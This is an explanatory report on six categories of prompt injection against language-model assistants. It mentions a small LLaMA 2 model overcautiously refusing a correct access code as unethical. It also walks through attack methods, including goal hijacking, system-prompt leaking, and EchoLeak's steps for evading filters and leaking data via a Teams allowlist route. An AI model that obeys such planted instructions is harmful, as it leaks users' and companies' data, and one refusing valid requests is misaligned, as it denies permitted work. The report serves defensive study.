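# Six categories of prompt injection and how their risks compare

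## What prompt injection is, and the six categories in brief

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker gets text into the model's input that overrides the instructions of the software's developer or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment tool. The developer instructs the model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and if the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction.

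The software developer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he recalls that it alludes to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and was meant for the specific problem of mixing trusted and untrusted material in the same input.

### One sequence of tokens

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers. The developer writes a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and the user types a message. An application combines these and adds outside data, such as a document, a web page or the output of a tool. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a mail program.

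OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how software assembles a model's input. Each piece becomes a message labeled with its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When the model calls a tool, the software adds the reply to the conversation as another message and runs the model again. The software converts all the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model receives one long sequence in which special markers show where each message begins and who supplied it.

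Those markers are part of the input like any other text. No separate component checks them and stops a command that came from the wrong source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which markers surrounded a passage. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so their style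 had more influence than the markers.

The gardening conversation was a case study on a single model, but the team found the same pattern in other models. They also found it in the case that matters most for injection, where text from a tool reads like a request from the user. In one model, user-styled text scored 99.7% as user text inside user markers and still scored 87.6% inside tool markers. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make a model send private data to an outsider. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where this confusion of roles was lowest and in 70% where it was highest. This correlation does not prove that the confusion causes the hijacking, but it is what one would expect if it did.

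An ordinary model gives a word the same numerical representation, or embedding, whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that the model represents data and instructions differently from the first layer onward. Models altered in this way separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training, though the improvement falls short of a guarantee. The lack of a boundary therefore results from how developers build current models, and other designs might not share it.

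### The formal version

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the now-standard formulation. The context is

C = (s, u, d)

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments. Those segments may be retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, replies from other agents or the contents of stored memory. The developer intends the model to follow the instructions in s and u and to treat everything in d as material. An attacker writes a text x and places it either in u, which is direct injection, or in one of the segments of d, which is indirect injection. The attack works if the model treats x as an instruction with authority and produces a response R that breaks the rules in s or defeats what the user meant by u.

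Models generate text partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. The attacker therefore looks for the x that makes this probability as large as possible:

Pr[ J(R, O) = true ]

Here O is the attacker's objective, and J is a test that returns "true" when the response achieves O in violation of the rules. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is an estimate of this quantity for the attacks researchers tried.

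Damianakis and Psounis note that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from about 10^250 different texts of fifty tokens. Nobody can list all the malicious ones, and an attacker can always reword an attack, which is why David C warns against filters that block known phrases.

### Who is supposed to have authority

The companies that make models have written down a ranking, though nothing in the sequence itself enforces one. Damianakis and Psounis condense several vendors' documents into the following tiers.

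| Authority | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The platform provider's system prompt |
| High | The developer's prompt and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's message and the user's own settings |
| Low or none | The model's earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, automatically saved memory, text quoted inside a user's message |

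This summary is not a standard, and the vendors differ in detail. OpenAI uses six levels (Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline and No Authority) and by default assigns tool outputs, quoted text, images and attachments to No Authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still gives every instruction a level. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to trust Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on the model), then users, but says this is "not a strict hierarchy". Documents, search results and tool results fall outside the order. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them and decide what to do based on what its operator and user want.

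A flat rule that a model must ignore every instruction it finds in d would make many products useless. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's README file, even though that file is data. OpenAI therefore lets users and developers delegate authority to such material, sometimes implicitly. It asks the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. An attacker can therefore succeed by making an unwanted instruction look intended.

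A model also follows the ranking only as far as training has taught it to. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a small model on simulated conversations in which a low-priority message tries to make it break a high-priority instruction, and a short program checks the result. GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. Such training helps, but unlike a properly enforced permission, it leaves failures for a persistent attacker to find.

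### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, a different attack in which someone persuades a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) objected to this usage and offered a test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Under this test, an attack counts as prompt injection only if it combines trusted text written by an application's developer with untrusted text. An attack that doesn't may still be a jailbreak.

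A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, while an injection targets the instructions of an application or a user. Damianakis and Psounis give examples of each without the other. An injection that makes a support bot recommend a competitor, or a translation tool write computer code, breaks only the application's rules, because safety training forbids neither act. A manipulative story sent to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there are no instructions to override.

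Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. If a user of a homework tutor overrides the developer's instructions to extract content that the underlying model should refuse to anybody, that single message is both. This may be one reason why classifications blur the two. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction is still worth keeping because forwarding mail is an ordinary request, so a model that never produces forbidden content could still forward someone's mail to a stranger.

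### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a careless developer builds a query by pasting text from a web form into a command, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with gaps in it and passes the visitor's text separately, as values for the gaps, so the database engine cannot interpret any of that text as an instruction.

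David C argues that language models cannot separate commands from data the way databases do. A database treats running a command and storing a value as different operations. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, so it has no separate channel for data. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data clearly, or scan it for suspicious text, but the model still processes instructions and data through the same operation.

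Willison holds that the two attacks share the same underlying problem. David C grants that they look alike, but objects that the likeness is likely to make a security engineer think a correct fix exists and only has to be applied. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can repair the classical cases, but David C argues that with a language model they should assume some attacks will get through, and use ordinary code outside the model to limit the damage. He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant would therefore lose access to any tool its user would not give the stranger.

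According to the post, prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. The "may" is warranted because architectural work such as *ASIDE* could eventually change this, but that work does not yet justify designing a product as though the problem were solved.

### Six ways into one assistant

An AI office assistant might read an employee's mail, search the company's files, view images, remember preferences between sessions and send messages. Its system prompt might contain instructions to help with correspondence and keep personnel records private.

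In direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the instruction in their own message. For example, the employee might tell the assistant to ignore the rule about personnel records.

Now suppose the employee is honest and asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction addressed to the assistant. This is indirect injection, in which a third party places an instruction in content that the model later reads for someone else. The employee may never notice it.

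In multimodal injection, the instruction arrives in an image, screen capture, audio or video instead of plain text. For example, the stranger's instruction might be in a picture attached to the email or in a voice recording.

When the employee asks about company policy, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and gives the results to the model along with the question. RAG poisoning means planting documents in that store so that a search retrieves them and they steer the answer. The attacker does not need to know which employee will ask or when.

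The harm can go beyond a bad answer because the assistant is also an agent, a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. An instruction in an email could lead it to search the company's files and send what it finds to the stranger. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. In agentic injection, the unwanted instruction changes what the agent does. In the cross-plugin form, the instruction arrives through one tool, here the mail reader, and makes the agent misuse another, here the file search or the messaging function. A plugin is a tool supplied as a separate add-on, often by a third party. David C says the potential damage is the same as if the attacker had direct access to those tools, which is the main reason for ranking agentic injection as the most dangerous category.

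Another category is memory persistence, in which injected text is stored in an assistant's long-term memory or settings and affects later sessions. For example, an instruction in an email might cause the assistant to save a false "preference", as if the employee had stated it. That preference could still affect the assistant long after the employee has deleted the email.

These six categories are an unofficial working classification, and one attack can belong to several of them. For example, a picture in a stranger's email that makes the assistant forward files is indirect, multimodal and agentic. Damianakis and Psounis compared the schemes of OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST, the US standards institute, and found that each divides the field by a different criterion and that they share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

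## Direct injection by the user

People demonstrated direct injection before any other category, because anyone who can type into a chatbot can try it. According to *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2022 and reported it privately. The weakness became widely known in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English to French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a mocking phrase, and the model did so. The attack still worked after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such tricks.

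Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" a day after Goodside's posts. He pointed out that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, which made the attack a security hole. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

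The obvious fixes failed quickly. Goodside suggested putting the user's text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it. Others suggested using a second model to detect attacks, and Marco Buono wrote an attack that included a line addressed to the detector. Within a week of naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection.

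### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, separated two of attackers' aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model drop its task and output something the attacker has chosen, as Goodside did with the translation. In prompt leaking, which researchers now often call system prompt extraction, the attacker makes the model reveal the developer's instructions. The remote-work bot also did this when a user asked for its initial instructions, replying that it was to respond to tweets with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form.

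Perez and Ribeiro took 35 sample application prompts from OpenAI's website and inserted short handwritten attacks where a user's text would go. Against the newest GPT-3 model they tested, their best hijacking attack succeeded in 58.6% of attempts, and in 70% when the phrase they wanted the model to print was harmless. Against the weakest model, it succeeded in only 13.8%. Leaking the prompt was harder, with a plain request to print it working in 2.9% of attempts and the best wording in 23.6%.

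System prompts soon became easier to leak. In early 2023, a user got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its internal name, "Sydney", and its rules, including the one against disclosing that name. A survey, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), reports a test in which five handwritten prompts extracted system prompts more than 60% of the time from every model tried, including GPT-4.

### What the public games collected

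Over the next two years, games and competitions produced far more attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with $37,500 in prizes in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Entrants had to make each of ten applications, such as a translation bot, output a set phrase or a hidden key. They solved nine of the ten within days, but nobody solved the last, which accepted only emojis.

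In the competition's practice area, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the roughly 42,000 prompts that entrants chose to submit for scoring. Most attempts at direct injection failed even against the models of 2023, but an attacker who can see the results can keep only the prompts that work.

In Tensor Trust, an online game simulating a bank, each player wrote a defence, which was a prompt that should make the model grant access only to someone with a secret code. Players also wrote attacks to break through each other's defences. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) published 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences from the game in *Tensor Trust*. Players pursued both of Perez and Ribeiro's aims, sometimes together. Many extracted the defence, read the code in it, and then typed the code.

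Toyer and colleagues used these attacks to test other models, and GPT-4 resisted hijacking much better than the rest. Perez and Ribeiro's finding that the strongest model was the easiest to hijack therefore does not hold in general. Some weaker models also scored well, but small versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 often refused the attacker's instructions because they refused instructions in general. One rejected a correct access code on the ground that it would be unethical to judge someone by a password.

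In Gandalf, an online game that the security company Lakera has run since May 2023, players try to extract a password from a model behind increasingly strong defences. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, report more than a million players and 40 million prompts and guesses. In a controlled experiment in late 2024, they randomly assigned players to different models and applications and collected 279,675 prompts. The hardest level combined a strict system prompt, a filter for certain strings and a second model that looked for malicious behaviour. Everyone who reached it had beaten those defences one at a time, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% beat the combination, depending on the application.

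The strict prompt made the model's answers to ordinary questions shorter and changed their content, a drawback that counting blocked requests would not reveal. Ending a session after three blocked attempts stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every separate defence. This measure suits direct injection especially well because the attacker is present in the session and learns by trial and error.

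All three projects used models that are now old. Their attacks are now used mainly as tests, and newer models do well on them. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's small GPT-5 Mini before giving it any extra training. It kept the password secret in 98% to 99% of cases when they used attacks from Gandalf, and it resisted 76% to 86% of the Tensor Trust attacks.

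### Training a model to rank its instructions

Toyer and colleagues put the defender's opening text in the system message and the attack in a user message. When they tried other arrangements with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results barely changed. The model gave too little weight to the "system" and "user" labels.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, set out to train a model to use a three-level ranking of instructions (system, user, tools). They divided lower-ranked instructions into those that fit the higher-ranked ones and those that don't. For example, a car-sales bot should agree to speak Spanish, but not to become a gardening assistant or sell a car for a dollar.

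Each kind needed its own training examples. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. A translation bot trained this way translates a sentence that contains a command instead of obeying the command. For system prompt extraction, the model learned to refuse requests for the prompt itself while still answering harmless questions, such as whether it has a web browser.

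Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and reported that its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. It also became better at protecting passwords, which they had left out of the training. Describing the ranking in a system prompt worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to strong attackers.

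Guo and colleagues' paper gives the details of the newer training behind GPT-5 Mini's improved scores, and states the intended behaviour as a rule. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source would accept, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format. If the user asks for the word "kiwi", the model should give a response that satisfies both instructions. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

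In each training exercise, an attacking model writes the lower-ranked message, tests it on the model being trained, is told whether the answer passed the program's check, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final version several times and receives a reward for each answer that passes the check. As that model improves, the attacker has to find messages that are harder to handle correctly.

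A model could score well in such a contest by refusing everything, so the researchers added exercises in which refusal counts as failure, such as one where the password is not confidential. When they left these exercises out, average resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Resistance figures therefore mean little unless refusal figures are reported with them.

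Guo and colleagues tested the trained model against human attackers. They hired 127 workers, offered bounties for successful attacks, and let the workers refine their attempts.

| Model attacked | Success per task | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini after training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| The same, with a monitor checking its answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

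Training cut the workers' success by about two-thirds, even though they tried harder. But when only one attempt in 250 worked against a model, the workers still succeeded in more than one task in ten because they kept trying. An automated attacker that the researchers trained against the finished model also succeeded more often as its training continued. The trained model scored slightly lower on tests of ordinary chat quality.

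OpenAI's larger models have since had a much lower rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks, and the company regards the test as saturated. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so this score measures Astra's resistance to a kind of attacker it was trained against. The test does not measure how often a person offered Guo and colleagues' bounties and given fifty attempts would succeed.

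Researchers are still extending the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and strengthens the training signal when the conflicting sources are further apart in rank. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that training on varied, artificial conflicts improves models' behaviour in realistic ones. Neither addresses a limit identified in *When Context Gets Root* (2026), which is that a model trained to trust a rank will trust whatever the surrounding software puts there. If the software labels a stranger's text as the user's, the training makes the model more likely to follow it.

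### Why the harm is usually limited

Someone who attacks a model through their own account mostly gets what that account could already reach. If the office assistant searches the company's files with each employee's own permissions, an employee who gets it to ignore the system prompt's rule about personnel records still finds no records, because the file server checks permissions separately.

The attacker's gains are often minor. A leaked prompt can give a competitor some of the developer's work, and Wallace and colleagues note that it can help in planning further attacks. A leak is serious if the prompt contains a password, which is a good reason to keep passwords out of prompts. The attacker may also get free use of a model that someone else pays for. Unlike the author of a malicious web page, this attacker has to use the service directly, so the operator can limit their attempts or close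 their account.

This reasoning fails when the model has privileges the user lacks. Suppose a parcel company's public support bot can look up any customer's order, and only its system prompt tells it to check who is asking. Anyone who overrides that prompt can then read other customers' addresses. The flaw is in the bot's permissions, and it would disappear under the rule David C passes on, which would give the bot only the privileges of the customer using it. Wallace and colleagues likewise write that injection can cause catastrophic harm if an application has confidential data or can act in the world. The remote-work bot was a milder case. It had no secrets worth stealing, but it let the strangers who hijacked it publish under the company's name, which they could not have done themselves.

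The other exception is a user who pastes in text that someone else wrote, such as a prompt recommended on a forum or a long email to be summarized. If the text contains an attacker's instruction, the user becomes the victim, and the attacker gains access to whatever the user's account can reach. Direct injection is usually considered mild because the person typing is also the attacker, which isn't true in this case.

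Malicious text that a user unknowingly pastes into a message does not fit neatly into either category. Damianakis and Psounis define direct injection as text in the user's message, but their description of the attacker assumes that the attacker is the user. Here the text is in the user's message, but someone else wrote it. This report classifies injections by who wrote them, so it counts this case as indirect.

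Text that a user pastes into a message reaches the model labeled as user input. Vendors' rankings of instruction sources give quoted text no authority of its own, but a user who pastes an email may not mark where it begins and ends. A translation bot can treat the whole message as text to translate, as Wallace and colleagues trained theirs to do, but a general assistant can't, because the message also contains the request it is supposed to carry out.

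## Indirect injection through content the model reads

A user can expose a model to an attack by pasting a stranger's text into a chat. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that software had begun to supply such text to models automatically. By early 2023, Bing Chat was answering questions from search results and could read whatever page the user had open, and Microsoft had announced assistants that would read mail. Research on prompt injection had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues called attacks through material the model reads "indirect prompt injection". In these attacks, the victim is the person who asks the assistant to read the material, and the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly.

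### From planted text to harm

An attacker puts text where a model is likely to read it. They can leave it on a web page, perhaps using search-engine tricks to attract visitors, or email it to a particular person. When a user later makes an ordinary request, such as for a summary of the page, the software fetches the text and adds it to the model's context. If the model obeys the text, it may give the user a false or slanted answer, or send the user's data to the attacker.

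Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat by hiding instructions in the code of web pages on their own computers and opening the pages in Microsoft's browser. One instruction told the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but left the method of persuasion open. A researcher posing as a journalist then asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked what they did for a living, and then asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in it and urged the "journalist" to click.

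In other demonstrations, Bing Chat promoted a fake gift card and gave false summaries of search results. It also followed jailbreak text from a web page, although it ended the conversation when a user typed such text into the chat. The researchers gave these as examples and did not report success rates. They also tried to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but their injections were much less effective inside larger programs.

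One planted page can reach many users because the attacker writes it once and every assistant that fetches it is exposed to the attack. If the attack succeeds in one of every thousand readings and assistants read the page a million times, it will succeed about a thousand times. These successes would probably cluster among users of the same product, since they usually share a model and text that works on it for one user is likely to work for others. The attacker gives up some control, though, and usually can't see the model's reply, choose the user's question or be sure that any assistant will fetch the text.

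### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats and passing what it finds to a model. Only employees can question it, but anyone can email an employee. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak company data. Aim Security's researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

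The email looked like a long collection of office guides on subjects such as training new staff and taking leave. Under each heading, it repeated the same instructions to take the most sensitive information in the model's context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Aim's researchers did not know exactly how Copilot searched a mailbox, but they expected an email covering many subjects to turn up in response to many questions, and in their tests it did.

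Several protections should have stopped this:

- **The injection filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model. The email got past it because the researchers had worded the instructions as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot.
- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. This was enough for a leak if the user clicked the link.
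- **The list of approved sites.** To do without the click, the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, because browsers load images automatically. Copilot's page could load images only from approved sites, and the attacker's server was not one of them. However, a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any outside address it received, so the request went through Teams and took the data with it.
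- **The source references.** Copilot normally shows which documents an answer draws on. The email told its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

Aim calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but people normally use Copilot by asking it questions.

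The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, any mail, files or chats it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could not browse the company's archive at will, but the instruction made Copilot select the most sensitive item available.

Microsoft released a first fix in April 2025, but new problems appeared in May, according to the news site The Decoder. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked form of link from outside email, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of such email.

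Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. That restriction would make Copilot less useful, since some answers depend on outside mail. They also recommend stricter control over which addresses the browser can contact, which could block the leak even if the model followed the injected instructions. They did not test either measure.

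Much of EchoLeak was familiar, although Aim describes it as the first practical attack of its kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, the product EchoLeak targeted, that was discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user still had to click. EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

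Another flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the model to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims.

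### How many injections are on the web

Researchers discovered EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines what people have actually planted on the web. Its authors searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so they reviewed the matches, partly by hand and in groups, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million.

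The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two catalogues of machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. They searched these catalogues for the phrases directly, so only the Common Crawl figures measure how common injections are. The table shows what the injections in the combined set were for; some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, usually by making it output junk | 8,894 |
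| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

Most of this is a dispute between site operators and the companies whose programs collect their pages. Site operators had written 81% of the Common Crawl injections, while visitors' comments and other posts accounted for less than 2%. About half of the combined set was in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers do not display. These injections can affect only systems that pass the headers to a model. Overall, 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors.

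The count is a minimum because it leaves out most social media, text inside images, and pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. The search also relied on known, mostly blunt English phrases, so it would probably miss an injection worded like the EchoLeak email.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search. The researchers looked for common phrases in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, used Gemini to classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results, instructions meant to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Injections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very low base. The malicious examples were mostly crude, and few used the more advanced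 methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

There is still little evidence of organised criminal use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint's researchers took identical wording on several websites as a sign of organised tooling, but this is weak evidence because people may be copying one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they studied, many of them defensive, and saw no proof of coordination.

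### How often they work

An injection on a web page does harm only if a model follows it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model four versions of every page, for a total of 5,200 attempts. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 attempts (1.6%).

The success rate depended heavily on the page's format. When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, 3.9% of attempts succeeded (8% for small models). When they kept the original HTML, the overall rate was 1.1%, probably because the HTML showed that the text was hidden. Only 0.2% succeeded when the models received the server's full response, but these inputs were often too long, and about a quarter of the attempts ended in an error. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

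These rates describe mostly crude text, much of it written by site owners who wanted to annoy or deter AI systems. The test also measured only whether a summary changed, so it can't show how often an injection would lead to theft or a harmful action.

### A contest for email attackers

A public contest that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 provides better evidence about determined attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which used a simulated email assistant that could read and send email. Contestants wrote an email to the assistant's imaginary user. They won a round if the email made the assistant send a message with specified contents to a specified address without alerting the defences. In the hardest rounds, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. The assistant used either Microsoft's Phi-3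 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Contestants knew roughly how the defences worked but could not see the assistant's replies. After each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, and there was no penalty for failing. 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded. Of about 371,000 emails, the assistant retrieved 362,000, and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant send a message, and about 3,000 of those messages had the right address and contents. (Damianakis and Psounis give a success rate of about 2%, but they count distinct texts and include another contest.)

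Emails that the defences caught controlled the model much more often, with about 19% triggering a message compared with 4% of undetected emails. Disguising an instruction well enough to pass a filter may therefore also make the model less likely to follow it.

As with direct injection, persistence made up for a low success rate per attempt. In the hardest setting with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat a text classifier eventually did. The share was 32% against another language model that judged the emails, and 17% against all the defences together. Across settings, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before they first beat the classifier and 506 times before they beat the judge. After the organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, nobody beat the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. Real attackers would rarely get such detailed feedback on hundreds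 of attempts against the same target, although they could perhaps practise on their own copy of a product.

The contest also helps explain why Microsoft's filter missed the EchoLeak email. Ordinary work email is full of instructions, and some of the winning entries looked just like it. One read like a note from a colleague who was in trouble with the boss and promised pizza and beer in return for sending a forgotten confirmation. The organisers later ran the classifiers on first-phase emails that had triggered a message. The classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of these emails, while the language-model judge caught 99.4%. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a filter should consider who an instruction is addressed to and whether the requested action fits what the user asked for.

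The contest emails still worked on some newer models. Using them unchanged, the organisers got GPT-5 mini to send an unauthorised message in 47% of attempts and GPT-5 in about 23%. These figures leave out the separate detection defences, so they are not comparable with the contest's rate of under 1%. The organisers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails using techniques from successful entries. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The organisers did not try to improve the ones that failed.

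## Multimodal injection through images, screens and sound

The contest emails and planted web pages carried their instructions as text, which a filter can at least read. Many models now also accept images, audio and video. The software converts a picture or recording into numerical representations and places them in the same sequence as the text, so an instruction can reach the model without anyone typing it into the input.

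Some of these attacks use words, written in a picture or spoken in a recording, which the model understands much as a person would. The attacker may make the writing too faint or small for people to notice. Voice assistants had a similar weakness before they used language models. In January 2017, a television presenter quoted a child's order to Amazon's Alexa, which activated devices in some viewers' homes.

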